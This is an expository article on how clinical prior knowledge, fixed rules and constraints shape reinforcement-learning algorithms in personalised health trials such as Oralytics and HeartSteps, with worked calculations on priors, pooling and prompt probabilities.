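# Clinical prior knowledge in reinforcement learning for personalised health interventions

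## Why treatment-learning algorithms run short of data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns by trial and feedback which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time. Health researchers use it to fit treatment to the person by deciding, for one patient at one moment, whether to send a reminder, which message to send or what dose to give. They have tested such algorithms in trials on physical activity, weight loss, medication taking, chronic pain and smoking, among other things.

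A single patient provides little data, and that data is noisy, so designers usually build in knowledge from clinicians, behavioural scientists and earlier trials. This knowledge about patients or treatments is called a clinical prior, and it can improve or worsen the algorithm's decisions. The less data the algorithm has, the more the prior matters.

### One trial, 140 decisions per person

Oralytics is a phone-based system that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe its first full trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from the dental clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Each received an app and an electric toothbrush with sensors, and stayed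 in the trial for 70 days. Twice a day, shortly before their usual morning and evening brushing, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, making 140 choices per person.

A decision time is a moment when the algorithm chooses an action for one person. An action is something the algorithm can do, which in Oralytics was to send a prompt or not. The trial's entry in the US registry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), describes three kinds of prompt (a gift of points, a donation to the person's chosen charity, and a piece of dental information), but the trial chose among them at random with equal probability, so the algorithm only had to learn whether to send one. The state is the information the algorithm has about the person at that time. In Oralytics it consisted of four facts: whether it was morning or evening, how well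 the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts had been sent that week, and whether the person had opened the app the day before.

Tooth decay takes far longer than 70 days to show, so the designers needed a proximal outcome, a short-term measure that stands in for the health goal. The design document, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), defines it as the seconds of brushing before the next decision time minus the seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage overbrushing. The reward, the number the algorithm tries to increase, was this figure minus a penalty for prompting someone who had already had many prompts.

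A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. The Oralytics policy gave probabilities, and a random draw then determined whether the prompt was sent. Oralytics was a micro-randomised trial, meaning that it randomised each person again at every decision time.

The algorithm itself was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that looks at the present situation and the immediate reward only. Its model of the reward has the form

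reward = baseline(*s*) + *a* × advantage(*s*) + noise,

where *s* is the state and *a* is 1 for a prompt and 0 for none. The advantage is the expected gain in reward from acting rather than not acting in that state. Nobody knows its value in advance, so the algorithm starts from a prior distribution, a set of probabilities over the unknown quantities, and updates it with data into a posterior distribution. In Oralytics the update came every Sunday morning.

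The policy then uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one under current beliefs. If the posterior distribution gives a 70% chance that a prompt helps in this state, plain Thompson sampling sends it with probability 0.7. Oralytics used a smoothed version, in which the probability of sending a prompt depends on the size of the likely advantage as well as its sign, and kept every probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

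The designers knew that a prompt today can affect how a person responds to a prompt tomorrow, but a bandit algorithm ignores this effect. A fuller algorithm would estimate how each action changes the next state. Trella and colleagues judged that 140 decision times, with few and noisy state features, would not support such estimates, and that an algorithm attempting them might learn little before the trial ended. They therefore chose a bandit and added a penalty for frequent prompts to the reward as a rough substitute for the delayed effects it ignores.

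### Where the data run out

Even 140 observations are few when the outcome is this noisy, though many clinical trials measure each patient only a handful of times. In ROBAS 3, an earlier study of 31 people that sent no prompts, 53% of sessions had no brushing, and the outcome averaged 63 seconds with a standard deviation of 75. The Oralytics trial was similar, with no brushing at 48% of decision times and an average within-person variance that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 62 seconds.

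If one person gets a prompt at half of the 140 decision times, the difference between their average brushing with and without a prompt has a standard error of about 10.5 seconds (62 × √(2/70)). If prompts add five seconds, one person's data are not enough to distinguish that gain from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 seconds takes about 2,500 decision times, or the complete trials of 18 people. The algorithm's problem is harder still, because this calculation treats decision times as independent and estimates only one average effect. The algorithm has to learn how the effect varies with the state, using a reward model with fifteen coefficients.

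Five seconds is only an illustration, but designers expect small effects. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, note that a digital prompt tends to have a small effect on a near-term reward, while mood, stress and company, which the system's sensors don't record, also affect the outcome. When they and their co-workers later built simulated participants to test the algorithm, they set the effects of a prompt at an eighth or a quarter of the typical effect of features such as time of day.

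People also differ. When the team built an earlier simulator, they first tried to fit one statistical model to all 32 participants of ROBAS 2, a predecessor study. The simulated brushing varied too little, both between people and within them, so they fitted a separate model to each person. A person may also change over the ten weeks as prompts become familiar or annoying, and data from the first two weeks would then predict the last two poorly.

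For many health goals, the reward that matters comes late. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) separates distal goals, such as being more active, from proximal ones, such as walking 7,000 steps on five days a week. An algorithm can get feedback on a proximal goal within days, but a distal goal may give only one data point per person, at the end. ADAPT, a trial for people in cardiac rehabilitation, faces this difficulty. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), it will enrol 150 patients for about 36 weeks each, and only about 75 will receive suggestions personalised by reinforcement learning. Each person stays much longer than in Oralytics, but the trial aims for lasting activity, which also takes longer to observe.

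Data are also lost when people find an app tiresome and delete it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems, treats such disengagement as one of the main limits on what an algorithm can learn from people. Software faults can also reduce the usable data. An engineering fault spoiled the records of 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

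The standard remedy is pooling, which means learning from several people's data together, fully or in part. Oralytics pooled fully, using everyone's data to update a single reward model. This speeds up learning but pulls each person's treatment towards what suits the average participant. The designers compared full pooling with a separate algorithm per person in twelve simulated versions of the trial. Full pooling gave better average brushing in all twelve, though by no more than about a second and a quarter. When they repeated the comparison after the trial, in a simulator fitted to the real participants, the gap was a third of a second (69.7 against 69.4), and there was practically no gap among the participants who brushed least. Pooling was probably the right choice here, but the benefit was small. It also doesn't remove the shortage of data, because the algorithm has no earlier participants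 to learn from when the first people join.

### Limits on exploring and on changing course

In other fields, an algorithm that is short of data can collect more. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes are harmless, and could explore far more than would be possible with patients. There is no comparable simulator of how a person decides whether to brush their teeth.

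Exploring means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them, at the risk of a worse result now. Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. In a trial, this loss falls mostly on people who join early, and they gain nothing from what the algorithm learns after they leave. Poorly chosen tooth-brushing prompts may annoy people and perhaps lead them to delete the app, but a wrong drug dose can injure them, so exploring the full range of doses at random is unacceptable.

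Researchers still need some randomness, because without it they cannot estimate afterwards what the prompts did. Partly for this reason, Oralytics kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. Even when the data strongly suggested that a prompt was useless in some state, the policy still sent it one time in five. These limits also restrict what personalisation can gain. If a prompt adds five seconds of brushing, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds at most three seconds on average.

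The designers also had to settle nearly everything before the trial. Clinical trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their protocol in advance, and in Oralytics the algorithm was part of the treatment under test. If researchers rewrote it partway through, nobody could say exactly which treatment the participants had received or repeat the trial. Trella and colleagues call such design decisions a "one-way door". The team did revise its 2022 plan before the trial began, changing both the probability range of 0.35 to 0.75 and the reward, which had been based on brushing time alone.

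During the trial, the weekly update changes the posterior distribution, and the policy with it, but the state features, the reward formula, the limits on the probabilities and the prior distribution stay fixed. The plan for handling breakdowns must also be written in advance. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the fallback rules of Oralytics and of MiWaves, a trial of prompts to help young adults cut down on cannabis. When the Oralytics algorithm went down for 23 participants in November 2023 and for 24 in January 2024, their phones used the last schedule of prompts stored on them. The team may repair the software during a trial but not redesign the algorithm. On the first day of MiWaves, a mix-up over who was still enrolled gave one participant the action meant for another, and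 the team corrected the software within a day and documented the error.

Prior knowledge matters more in a registered trial than in an ordinary software product. A company that notices a bad assumption in its software can replace it the same week, but a bad assumption in a trial stays until the end unless the trial collects enough data to outweigh it.

### What prior knowledge buys, and at what price

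The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of its variance, which is the scatter from chance in the data, and the square of its bias, which is its systematic error. Prior knowledge lowers the variance but may increase the bias. The Oralytics figures illustrate this trade-off. Suppose a designer ignores all data and guesses the effect of a prompt. The guess has bias but no variance. An estimate from one person's complete record has, in this simplified picture, no bias and a standard error of 10.5 seconds, so the guess is more accurate if it is wrong by less than 10.5 seconds, a modest requirement for an expert. The pooled records of 72 people give a standard error of about 1.2 seconds, so the guess would have to be within 1.2 seconds of the average effect, and few experts could be sure of that.

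A prior distribution is a compromise between the guess and the record. Say the designer puts the effect at *m* seconds, give or take *τ*, and the data give an estimate *d* with standard error *e*. For bell-shaped distributions the posterior mean is

*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *e*²).

With *τ* at 10 seconds, one person's whole record gets a weight *w* of 0.47, and the pooled records of 72 people get 0.98. A wrong *m* therefore biases the algorithm early on but has little effect by the end. With *τ* at 1 second, the pooled records get only 0.39, and the error persists beyond the trial. The result therefore depends heavily on how confident the designers were, as well as on whether they were right. A misspecified prior is one that gives the truth too little probability or rules it out.

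In Oralytics, the prior distribution alone set the probabilities of prompting until the first weekly update after the fifteenth participant had joined, a period the designers expected to last about five weeks. Its values came from a pilot with nine people and the scientific team's judgement. If that judgement was good, it spared the early participants several weeks of near-random prompting, but if it was poor, they were prompted badly.

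A fixed constraint is a clinical prior that the algorithm cannot revise, such as a forbidden dose. In the formula, *τ* is zero, so *w* is also zero and no amount of data changes the estimate. Oralytics had many fixed constraints, including the limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty for frequent prompts and the decision to model only the immediate reward. A rule that forbids an action also prevents anyone from collecting data on it, so if the rule is mistaken, nobody can discover this from the trial's own records. That is acceptable for a lethal dose, but much less clearly so for a belief about, say, which messages suit older patients. A prior distribution that favours the same belief would still allow the data to correct it.

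The algorithms discussed so far learn online, updating while they treat people. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from records of past decisions, without trying it on anyone. Hospital records can cover far more patients than a trial, and nobody is put at risk while the algorithm learns, but the records show only the results of what clinicians chose to do. Off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how a policy that was not followed would have done, therefore becomes unreliable wherever the new policy departs from clinicians' habits. The Oralytics team faced an extreme case with data from ROBAS 3, which followed 31 people for 90 days (up to 5,580 brushing sessions) but sent no prompts, so the data held no information about what a prompt would do.

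## Expert knowledge as a starting probability distribution

The Oralytics team published the numbers in its prior distribution and the steps that produced them, so readers can trace how clinical judgement entered a running algorithm.

### The reward model and its update

The reward model takes the four facts that make up a person's state, with time of day coded as 0 for morning and 1 for evening, and adds a constant 1, whose coefficient is the intercept. The designers rescaled recent brushing and recent prompts to run from −1 to 1, so zero stands for about 90 seconds of brushing and for prompts at half of the decision times. Write *f*(*s*) for the five values in state *s*, and *f*(*s*)·β for their sum after multiplying each by its own coefficient. The reward model is

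reward = *f*(*s*)·α₀ + π *f*(*s*)·α₁ + (*a* − π) *f*(*s*)·β + noise,

where *a* marks a prompt as before and π is the probability of a prompt that the algorithm used at that moment. α₀, α₁ and β hold five coefficients each. The advantage is *f*(*s*)·β, and the first two terms make up the baseline.

Subtracting π from *a*, which is called action centring, protects the estimate of the advantage from errors in the baseline. Suppose brushing declines over the weeks in a way the features miss, while the probability of prompting rises. An ordinary regression might then attribute the decline to the prompts. With centring, the multiplier *a* − π averages zero in every state because *a* equals 1 with probability π, so errors in the baseline cancel out on average. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes the design of an earlier algorithm with the same reward model, the estimate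 of the advantage stays unbiased even when the baseline is wrong, provided the advantage has the right form.

The model is a Bayesian linear regression, in which the coefficients start with a normal (bell-shaped) prior distribution and the noise is also normal. The update is the same weighted average of guess and data as before, restated in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. For a single coefficient, with all the others known,

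new precision = prior precision + sum of *x*²/σ²,

new mean = (prior precision × prior mean + sum of *xy*/σ²) / new precision,

where *x* is the number that multiplies the coefficient at each decision, *y* is the part of the reward that the other terms leave unexplained, and σ² is the noise variance. For all fifteen coefficients together, the algorithm does the same with matrices:

Σ_post = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Σ_prior⁻¹)⁻¹,

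μ_post = Σ_post (ΦᵀR/σ² + Σ_prior⁻¹ μ_prior).

Here μ and Σ are the means and variances of the coefficients, Φ has one row of fifteen multipliers per decision, and R lists the rewards. The prior therefore acts like a batch of data collected before the trial. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the prior as reducing the effect of a finite sample.

### How the team set the numbers

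*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes an earlier version of the design, which took its prior values from the ROBAS 2 study. ROBAS 2 sent no prompts, so it could inform the baseline but provided no direct evidence on the advantage of prompting. The nine-person pilot did send prompts, and the final prior came from that pilot.

Trella and colleagues fitted the reward model separately to each pilot participant's data, with brushing as the outcome. Each participant had only 70 decisions for fifteen coefficients, so the team added a slight penalty on large coefficients to keep the fits stable. They then took the mean and standard deviation of the nine estimates of each coefficient. They also divided each estimate by the standard deviation of that participant's outcome, and treated a feature as important if the average of these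 scaled estimates was above 0.15 or below -0.15. Important features kept their pilot mean and standard deviation as the prior mean and standard deviation. The other features got a prior mean of zero and half their pilot standard deviation, so that the trial would need more data to move their coefficients away from zero. The team calls the factor of two "an arbitrary choice".

The noise variance, 3,878, is the average residual variance of the nine fits and is very close to the average within-person variance of the full trial (3,883).

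The table gives the results for the advantage, in seconds of brushing. The coefficients in α₁ received the same prior as those in β.

| Advantage coefficient | Pilot average | Pilot SD | Prior mean | Prior SD | Decisions that weigh as much as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | −2 | 23 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| Recent brushing | 1 | 65 | 0 | 33 | 14 |
| Recent prompts | −17 | 69 | 0 | 35 | 13 |
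| Opened app the day before | 53 | 56 | 53 | 56 | 5 |
| Intercept | −57 | 35 | 0 | 17 | 54 |

The intercept was an exception to the rule, under which it should have kept its pilot average of −57 because its standardised effect of −0.86 was the largest of the five. Taken literally, that average means that a prompt made people who had not opened the app brush for almost a minute less. The scientists considered this implausible, since a prompt should either improve the next brushing or leave it unchanged, so they declared the intercept unimportant.

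It was reasonable to distrust the pilot, which had nine participants whose records were not independent because a pooled algorithm chose their prompts. But the prior discarded only part of the pilot's estimate. The regression had estimated the intercept (−57) and the app-opening coefficient (+53) jointly, and the estimated effect of a prompt on a pilot participant who had opened the app was their sum, about −5 seconds. The prior dropped the intercept and kept the app-opening coefficient, so it started from a gain of 53 seconds for participants who had opened the app, where the pilot had found roughly none. That is a very large effect, given that the average brushing score in ROBAS 3 was 63 seconds and the team expected prompts to do little. The median of the nine app-opening estimates was only 21, so a few participants probably account for much of the average.

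### What the prior weighs

The standard deviations determine how quickly data can correct a prior mean. Consider the intercept alone, with the other coefficients treated as known and a prompt probability of 0.5. The multiplier *a* − π is then either 0.5 or −0.5, and its square is 0.25. Dividing that by the noise variance of 3,878 shows that each decision adds about 0.000064 to the precision. The prior precision is 1/17², or about 0.0035, so the data take about 54 decisions to carry as much weight as the prior.

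If the estimated effect of a prompt after the first 54 decisions is 10 seconds, the posterior mean is 5 seconds, halfway between that estimate and the prior mean of zero. One person provides 54 decisions in 27 days, but a trial that pools data from fifteen people collects them in two days. The real algorithm learns somewhat more slowly. Each decision carries less information when π is at its limit of 0.2 or 0.8, so it takes 84 decisions rather than 54 to give the data the same weight as the prior. The algorithm also has to separate the intercept from fourteen other coefficients.

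The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the other coefficients, counting only decisions where the feature is 1 or −1. The prior's boldest assumption, the 53 seconds, has the weight of five decisions, while the assumption that a prompt works equally well in the morning and the evening has the weight of 108 evening decisions. The halving rule partly explains this difference, because it made the prior hardest to change where the pilot had shown little.

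### What the prior did to the first participants

For someone who opened the app the day before, with the other features at zero, the advantage is the sum of the intercept and the app-opening coefficient. Its prior mean is 53 seconds and its standard deviation is √(56² + 17²), about 58.5. Under a normal prior, the advantage is positive with probability 0.82, so plain Thompson sampling would prompt this person 82% of the time. For someone who had not opened the app, the prior mean is zero and the probability of a prompt is 0.5.

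Smoothing in Oralytics lowered these figures. Its smoothing function turns each possible value of the advantage into a probability of sending a prompt, between 0.2 and 0.8, which rises steeply when the advantage is within a few seconds of zero. The algorithm then averages these probabilities over the distribution. By this calculation, 0.82 becomes about 0.68 and 0.5 becomes about 0.46. On the first morning, a participant recorded as having no brushing and no prompts so far would have had a probability of about 0.49.

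In practice, the prior meant that people who had opened the app got noticeably more prompts, and everyone else got prompts at close to random. The first group was small because a phone fetched a new schedule of prompts only when its owner opened the app, and the schedule for any later day was set as if the app had stayed closed. So the higher probability reached only people who had opened the app the day before and opened it again that day.

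### Priors from an earlier trial

The method for building the Oralytics prior came almost unchanged from HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of walking. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) reports that researchers have run four HeartSteps trials since 2015, each of which refined the algorithm or the protocol. The first trial, V1, lasted six weeks and randomised suggestions five times a day without a learning algorithm. V2 lasted 90 days per person and used an algorithm whose prior came from V1. The reward was the logarithm of the step count in the half hour after each decision.

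In *Personalized HeartSteps*, the team ran one regression on the V1 data of all participants, using a method that allows for repeated measurements on the same person. If a feature was statistically significant, the team used its estimate as the prior mean. They set the prior standard deviation to the standard deviation of the estimates from separate regressions for each of 37 participants. Features that were not significant got a prior mean of zero and half that standard deviation, as in Oralytics, to keep the algorithm stable.

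V1 had not recorded how much people used the app, but the scientists believed that app use affected the response to suggestions. They included it in the advantage with a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation equal to the average of those for the other features. The scientists judged the effect worth learning about but did not specify its size or direction.

HeartSteps V2 learned about each person separately, so the spread between people was a sensible width for its prior, assuming new participants varied as much as those in V1. Oralytics used the same kind of width for a coefficient that all its participants shared. The uncertainty about an average over nine people is only a third of the spread between them. If the designers had trusted the pilot average as an estimate for the new trial, the prior for the app-opening coefficient would have had a standard deviation of 19 rather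 than 56, and the weight of about 45 decisions instead of five. The wider prior was fortunate, given what that coefficient was.

An earlier trial is also a guide only to people and circumstances like its own. V1 enrolled sedentary adults, while V2 recruited people with stage 1 hypertension and used a different set of messages and a smartwatch. Gazi and colleagues warn that even after extensive earlier data collection, the people in a new deployment may differ significantly from those in the last one, and that digital technology changes within a few years. Researchers usually allow for such differences by widening the prior, but they cannot determine from the V1 data how much wider it should be.

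One piece of V1 knowledge entered V2 outside the prior distribution, as part of an estimate of the delayed harm from sending too many suggestions. The algorithm compared the advantage with this estimate before deciding. Each night it recalculated the estimate as a weighted average of a V1 figure and a figure from the participant's own data. The weights stayed the same throughout the trial, whereas Bayesian updating would have reduced the V1 figure's share as data came in. The team chose the weights by simulation. When they tried the procedure on three different subsets of the V1 participants, it gave the V1 figure shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9, so the data evidently did little to determine the right weight.

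### Default priors

LowSalt4Life 2 tests an app that helps people with hypertension eat less salt. When the phone's location shows that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the system decides whether to send a notification. The reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Half of the participants get the app alone, and half get the app with notifications (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). For two months, the notification group receives a notification at 80% of arrivals. The trial then randomises that group again, moving half of it to a learning algorithm that updates for each person two and four months after recruitment.

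This was the second LowSalt4Life trial, but the team does not describe carrying over any estimates from the first. Their model uses weakly informative default priors, which set a rough scale for plausible effects without favouring a direction. They pull interactions between features towards zero more strongly than the effects of single features. This general belief that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones requires no knowledge of salt or hypertension.

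A default prior mainly keeps the algorithm working by keeping its estimates finite. With a yes-or-no reward, a few records can be predicted perfectly by chance. If every holiday arrival at a restaurant happened to end with the participant opening the app, for example, the best-fitting coefficient would be infinite and the software might fail during the trial. Small, lopsided data sets are likely because people arrive at a store or restaurant only two to four times a week.

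Specific judgement enters elsewhere in the design, such as in how the system handles situations it has no data on yet. On the first cold day of a trial that began in summer, for example, the system may treat "cold" as "cool", the nearest category it has seen, and use the probability for that category. This is also a clinical prior, although nobody wrote it down as a distribution.

### Asking experts formally

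Statisticians use a more systematic method, called expert elicitation, to turn opinion into a prior. An interviewer asks each expert about quantities they can picture, such as the extra seconds of brushing after a prompt. The expert gives a value that is as likely to be too high as too low, then a range that the true value should rarely fall outside. The interviewer fits a distribution to the answers, shows the expert what it implies, and corrects it where the expert disagrees. A further step combines the experts' distributions. Some researchers now ask language models such questions too.

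The Oralytics, HeartSteps and LowSalt4Life 2 teams instead settled their priors through discussion, with pilot estimates or standard defaults available. A formal procedure might have caught one mismatch. The Oralytics scientists believed that a prompt could not reduce immediate brushing, but the prior they gave the intercept, with mean zero and standard deviation 17, puts half its probability on a reduction. A distribution confined to positive values would have matched their belief but made the update more complicated. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* identifies choosing a suitable representation for prior information as the first difficulty of the approach.

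Elicitation also carries a risk because people are often too sure of their estimates. Suppose an expert is 90% certain that a prompt adds between 0 and 10 seconds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 seconds. In the Oralytics model, a prior this narrow would carry as much weight as data from 1,700 decisions, or the complete records of 12 participants. The modest-sounding interval may well be right, but to justify it the expert would have to know the effect about as precisely as a small trial could measure it.

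### Priors from the other participants

Partial pooling lies between full pooling and a separate algorithm for each person. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, write each person's coefficients as

*w*ᵢ = *w*_pop + *u*ᵢ,

where *w*_pop is common to the population and *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s own deviation from it, which statisticians call a random effect. The deviations have mean zero and a variance that describes how much people differ. For any one participant, the estimate of *w*_pop from everyone else then acts as the prior mean, and the variation between people acts as the prior width.

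In an example with two people and one coefficient, Tomkins and colleagues show that as the variance of the deviations shrinks to zero, both people get the same estimate, based on their combined data. As the variance grows without limit, each person's estimate depends only on their own data. In Oralytics, the estimate from one participant's complete record has a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. If the true effect of a prompt varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, that estimate should get a weight of 0.18, with the rest going to the population estimate. If the standard deviation is 20 seconds, the weight should be 0.78.

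This standard deviation is unknown before the trial, so the algorithm estimates it from the accumulating data by empirical Bayes, choosing the value that makes the observed rewards most probable. The population coefficients still need an ordinary prior. In a feasibility study, the team ran IntelligentPooling for ten participants in the HeartSteps V2 trial and took the population prior from V1. Ten earlier V2 participants had supplied another 107 records by the day the first of the new group joined. Decisions for each new participant therefore drew on V1, the earlier V2 participants and the rest of the new group, as well as the participant's own records.

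Those records were scarce because the system could only consider a suggestion when the person was not already active and the devices were connected. That left about 23% of the 450 planned decision times, or around 100 per person. When Tomkins and colleagues reran the learning step on the data without pooling, the coefficients hardly moved from their prior values over the whole study, whereas they moved clearly with partial or full pooling. Without pooling, the V1 prior would in effect have been the treatment policy for all 90 days. In the estimates, one participant seemed to respond to suggestions in a situation where another showed little sign of responding, so full pooling might have sent the second person too many. With only ten participants, the study shows that the method can run in a trial but gives little evidence of how much partial pooling helps.

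Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a similar algorithm, *reBandit*, for MiWaves, the cannabis trial. Each participant would be in the study for 30 days and 60 decisions, which the team judged too little data to run a separate algorithm for each person. reBandit combines random effects with a prior from existing data. The team also worried about reliability, because estimating the variation between people requires a numerical search at each update, and a search that fails during a registered trial is a serious problem. They could not get the published IntelligentPooling code to run, and they wrote their own update to work unattended with more people and more features. Oralytics avoided the problem by pooling fully. LowSalt4Life 2 uses partial pooling but updates each person's rule only twice, partly to limit computation.

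### Choosing the width and setting effects to zero

Leaving a feature out of the advantage is a stronger assumption than giving its coefficient a prior mean of zero, because data cannot reverse the omission. HeartSteps V2 used both approaches. The V1 analysis found that steps in the previous half hour strongly predicted steps in the next half hour but did not significantly predict the effect of a suggestion, so the designers kept that feature in the baseline and left it out of the advantage.

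Leaving features out helps when data are scarce. LowSalt4Life 2 might have five yes-or-no features and a notification. A model with only their separate effects has 6 coefficients, and one that also includes pairwise interactions has 50, by the count of Gonzalez and colleagues. Their algorithm starts with a simple model and adds an interaction only once the data vary enough to estimate it, up to a fixed limit on the number of terms. An interaction left out at first can therefore be added later in the trial, which seems better than excluding it permanently beforehand.

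The cut-offs are somewhat questionable. With 37 participants, a real effect can easily miss statistical significance, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the effect is zero. In the Oralytics pilot, prompts appeared to work less well on people who had recently received many of them. The standardised effect was −0.14, just short of the cut-off of 0.15 in size, so the team set the prior mean to zero. With a slightly lower cut-off, the prior would have favoured a smaller benefit from the next prompt for heavily prompted people. The penalty for frequent prompts in the reward partly served the same purpose, but the team chose it separately.

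Under plain Thompson sampling, a prior with its mean at zero leads to a prompt half the time, so it is not neutral for the person receiving the prompts either. One early participant in HeartSteps V2 did not respond to suggestions, and the estimated effect fell below zero, but the algorithm kept sending them with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The team thought this was probably too often for a three-month study, and suggested prompting less when there is little evidence of benefit. The Oralytics smoothing function does this to some extent, giving a probability of about 0.3 when the advantage is known to be exactly zero. At the start of the trial, however, the prior had a standard deviation of 17 seconds on the intercept, which gave a probability of about 0.46. The probability could fall to 0.3 only after data had narrowed the distribution. A narrower prior around zero would have meant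 fewer prompts from the first day.

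## Expert knowledge as fixed rules, reward terms and causal diagrams

Data can, at least in principle, revise every number in a prior distribution. Designers also build in knowledge that data does not update, such as the list of permitted actions, the reward formula and the choice of which variables may influence one another. This fixed knowledge leaves the algorithm with less to learn than a prior distribution does, because the algorithm uses no data to check it, but for the same reason any mistakes in it persist.

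### Limits on actions

The most basic limit on an algorithm is the set of actions it can choose from. The Oralytics algorithm could send a prompt or not, but it could not telephone the participant or suggest a different brushing time. PEARL, a randomised trial of messages that encourage walking, restricted its algorithm to messages based on a theory of behaviour change. Designers seldom describe the set of actions as an assumption, but an algorithm cannot learn that an option they left out would have worked better.

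The set of permitted drug treatments has to vary from patient to patient. In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) apply fixed rules to each treatment the algorithm proposes before it reaches the patient. The algorithm proposes one of five treatments, considering only those that clinicians were likely to choose in similar situations. The system then checks that the patient's vital signs and the dose are within set limits, that the drug does not form a forbidden combination with another and that the data are good enough to act on. If a check fails, the system falls back on a conservative treatment. If the patient's oxygen is critically low, it also asks a human expert.

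Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients. Their safety score is the share of steps at which the proposed treatment passes the gate, so it measures agreement with the rules and misses any harm the rules do not cover. The simulator draws each patient's starting glucose, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and the gate accepts values from 0.3 to 0.7. About a third of patients therefore start outside the glucose range, even before the other ranges are considered. Whoever chose the fallback treatment in effect chose the treatment for many of the sickest patients, and the algorithm learns little about what else might have helped them.

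A related method, called a mask, removes unsuitable actions before the algorithm chooses, but it can remove only those its designers specified. *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* describes a mask that removes clinically infeasible actions in simulated diagnostic cases. The trained policy avoided over 96% of harmful actions.

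Some limits protect people from interruption. ADAPT makes no decisions on Sundays, and a participant can switch off activity suggestions for a while, which leaves "no suggestion" as the only available action. Karine and Marlin, in *Using LLMs to improve RL policies in personalized health adaptive interventions*, let users write down their own preferences and constraints, which a language model then uses to filter the algorithm's choice. This could bring in facts that no clinician or sensor has, such as a twisted ankle, but they have so far tested it only in a simulator.

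Minimum and maximum probabilities are a different kind of limit. HeartSteps V2 turned the probability *p* from its learning algorithm into

probability of a suggestion = min(1 − ε₀, max(*p*, ε₁)),

so that sending nothing always had a probability of at least ε₀ and sending a suggestion at least ε₁. As in Oralytics, the limits preserve the randomness that later analysis needs. *Personalized HeartSteps* adds that they keep the algorithm exploring instead of locking itself into one policy. ADAPT uses 0.1 and 0.9.

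Even if prompts proved useless, participants would still receive an average of 28 each under the Oralytics minimum, and about one suggestion a week under the ADAPT minimum. Unlike a ban, a minimum probability makes the algorithm keep trying an action even when the data suggest it is a poor choice, so it suits only actions that are safe to try.

### Why a ban is not a large penalty

A designer could attach a large negative reward to a dangerous action instead of banning it. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that this is not enough for hard clinical exclusions, because an algorithm can accept the penalty in exchange for other rewards. Suppose a drug combination raises the reward by 1 on average but causes a serious bleed in one patient in 2,000, and the designer has set the reward for a bleed at −1,000. The expected penalty of 0.5 is smaller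 than the gain, so an algorithm that correctly maximises expected reward will prescribe a combination the clinicians wanted to exclude.

Scarce data make this worse. If the true risk is one in 500, the expected penalty is 2 and the combination is not worth using. But a record of 200 uses has a 67% chance of containing no bleed, and an algorithm that learns the risk from such a record will underestimate it. If the designer attached the penalty to the prescription instead of the bleed, the algorithm would usually have to prescribe the combination to someone before it learned of the penalty. In a linear reward model like the one in Oralytics, a single reward of −1,000 would also distort the estimates for every other state. A ban avoids these problems by removing the action before the algorithm compares values.

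A limit on harm can also enter the objective as a constraint. The algorithm then solves

maximise E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …] subject to E[*c*₁ + γ*c*₂ + γ²*c*₃ + …] ≤ *d*,

where E means the expected value, *r* is the reward at each decision, *c* is a separate cost and *d* is the most cost the designer will accept. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later decisions less weight. In diabetes care, the cost might be 1 for every day with dangerously low blood sugar. A common method of solution is to maximise *r* − λ*c*, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The multiplier λ acts like the weight on a penalty, but the limit determines its size. This suits clinicians, who can probably say how many low-sugar days are tolerable more easily than how many good days would make up for one bad one.

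However, the constraint applies to an average. A limit of one low-sugar day per 200 patient-days allows a policy that keeps 199 patients safe and leaves one with low blood sugar every day. Zhao warns that limits on averages may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that rules on individual actions and clinicians' authority may also be necessary. The algorithm must also estimate the constrained quantity from the same scarce data as the reward.

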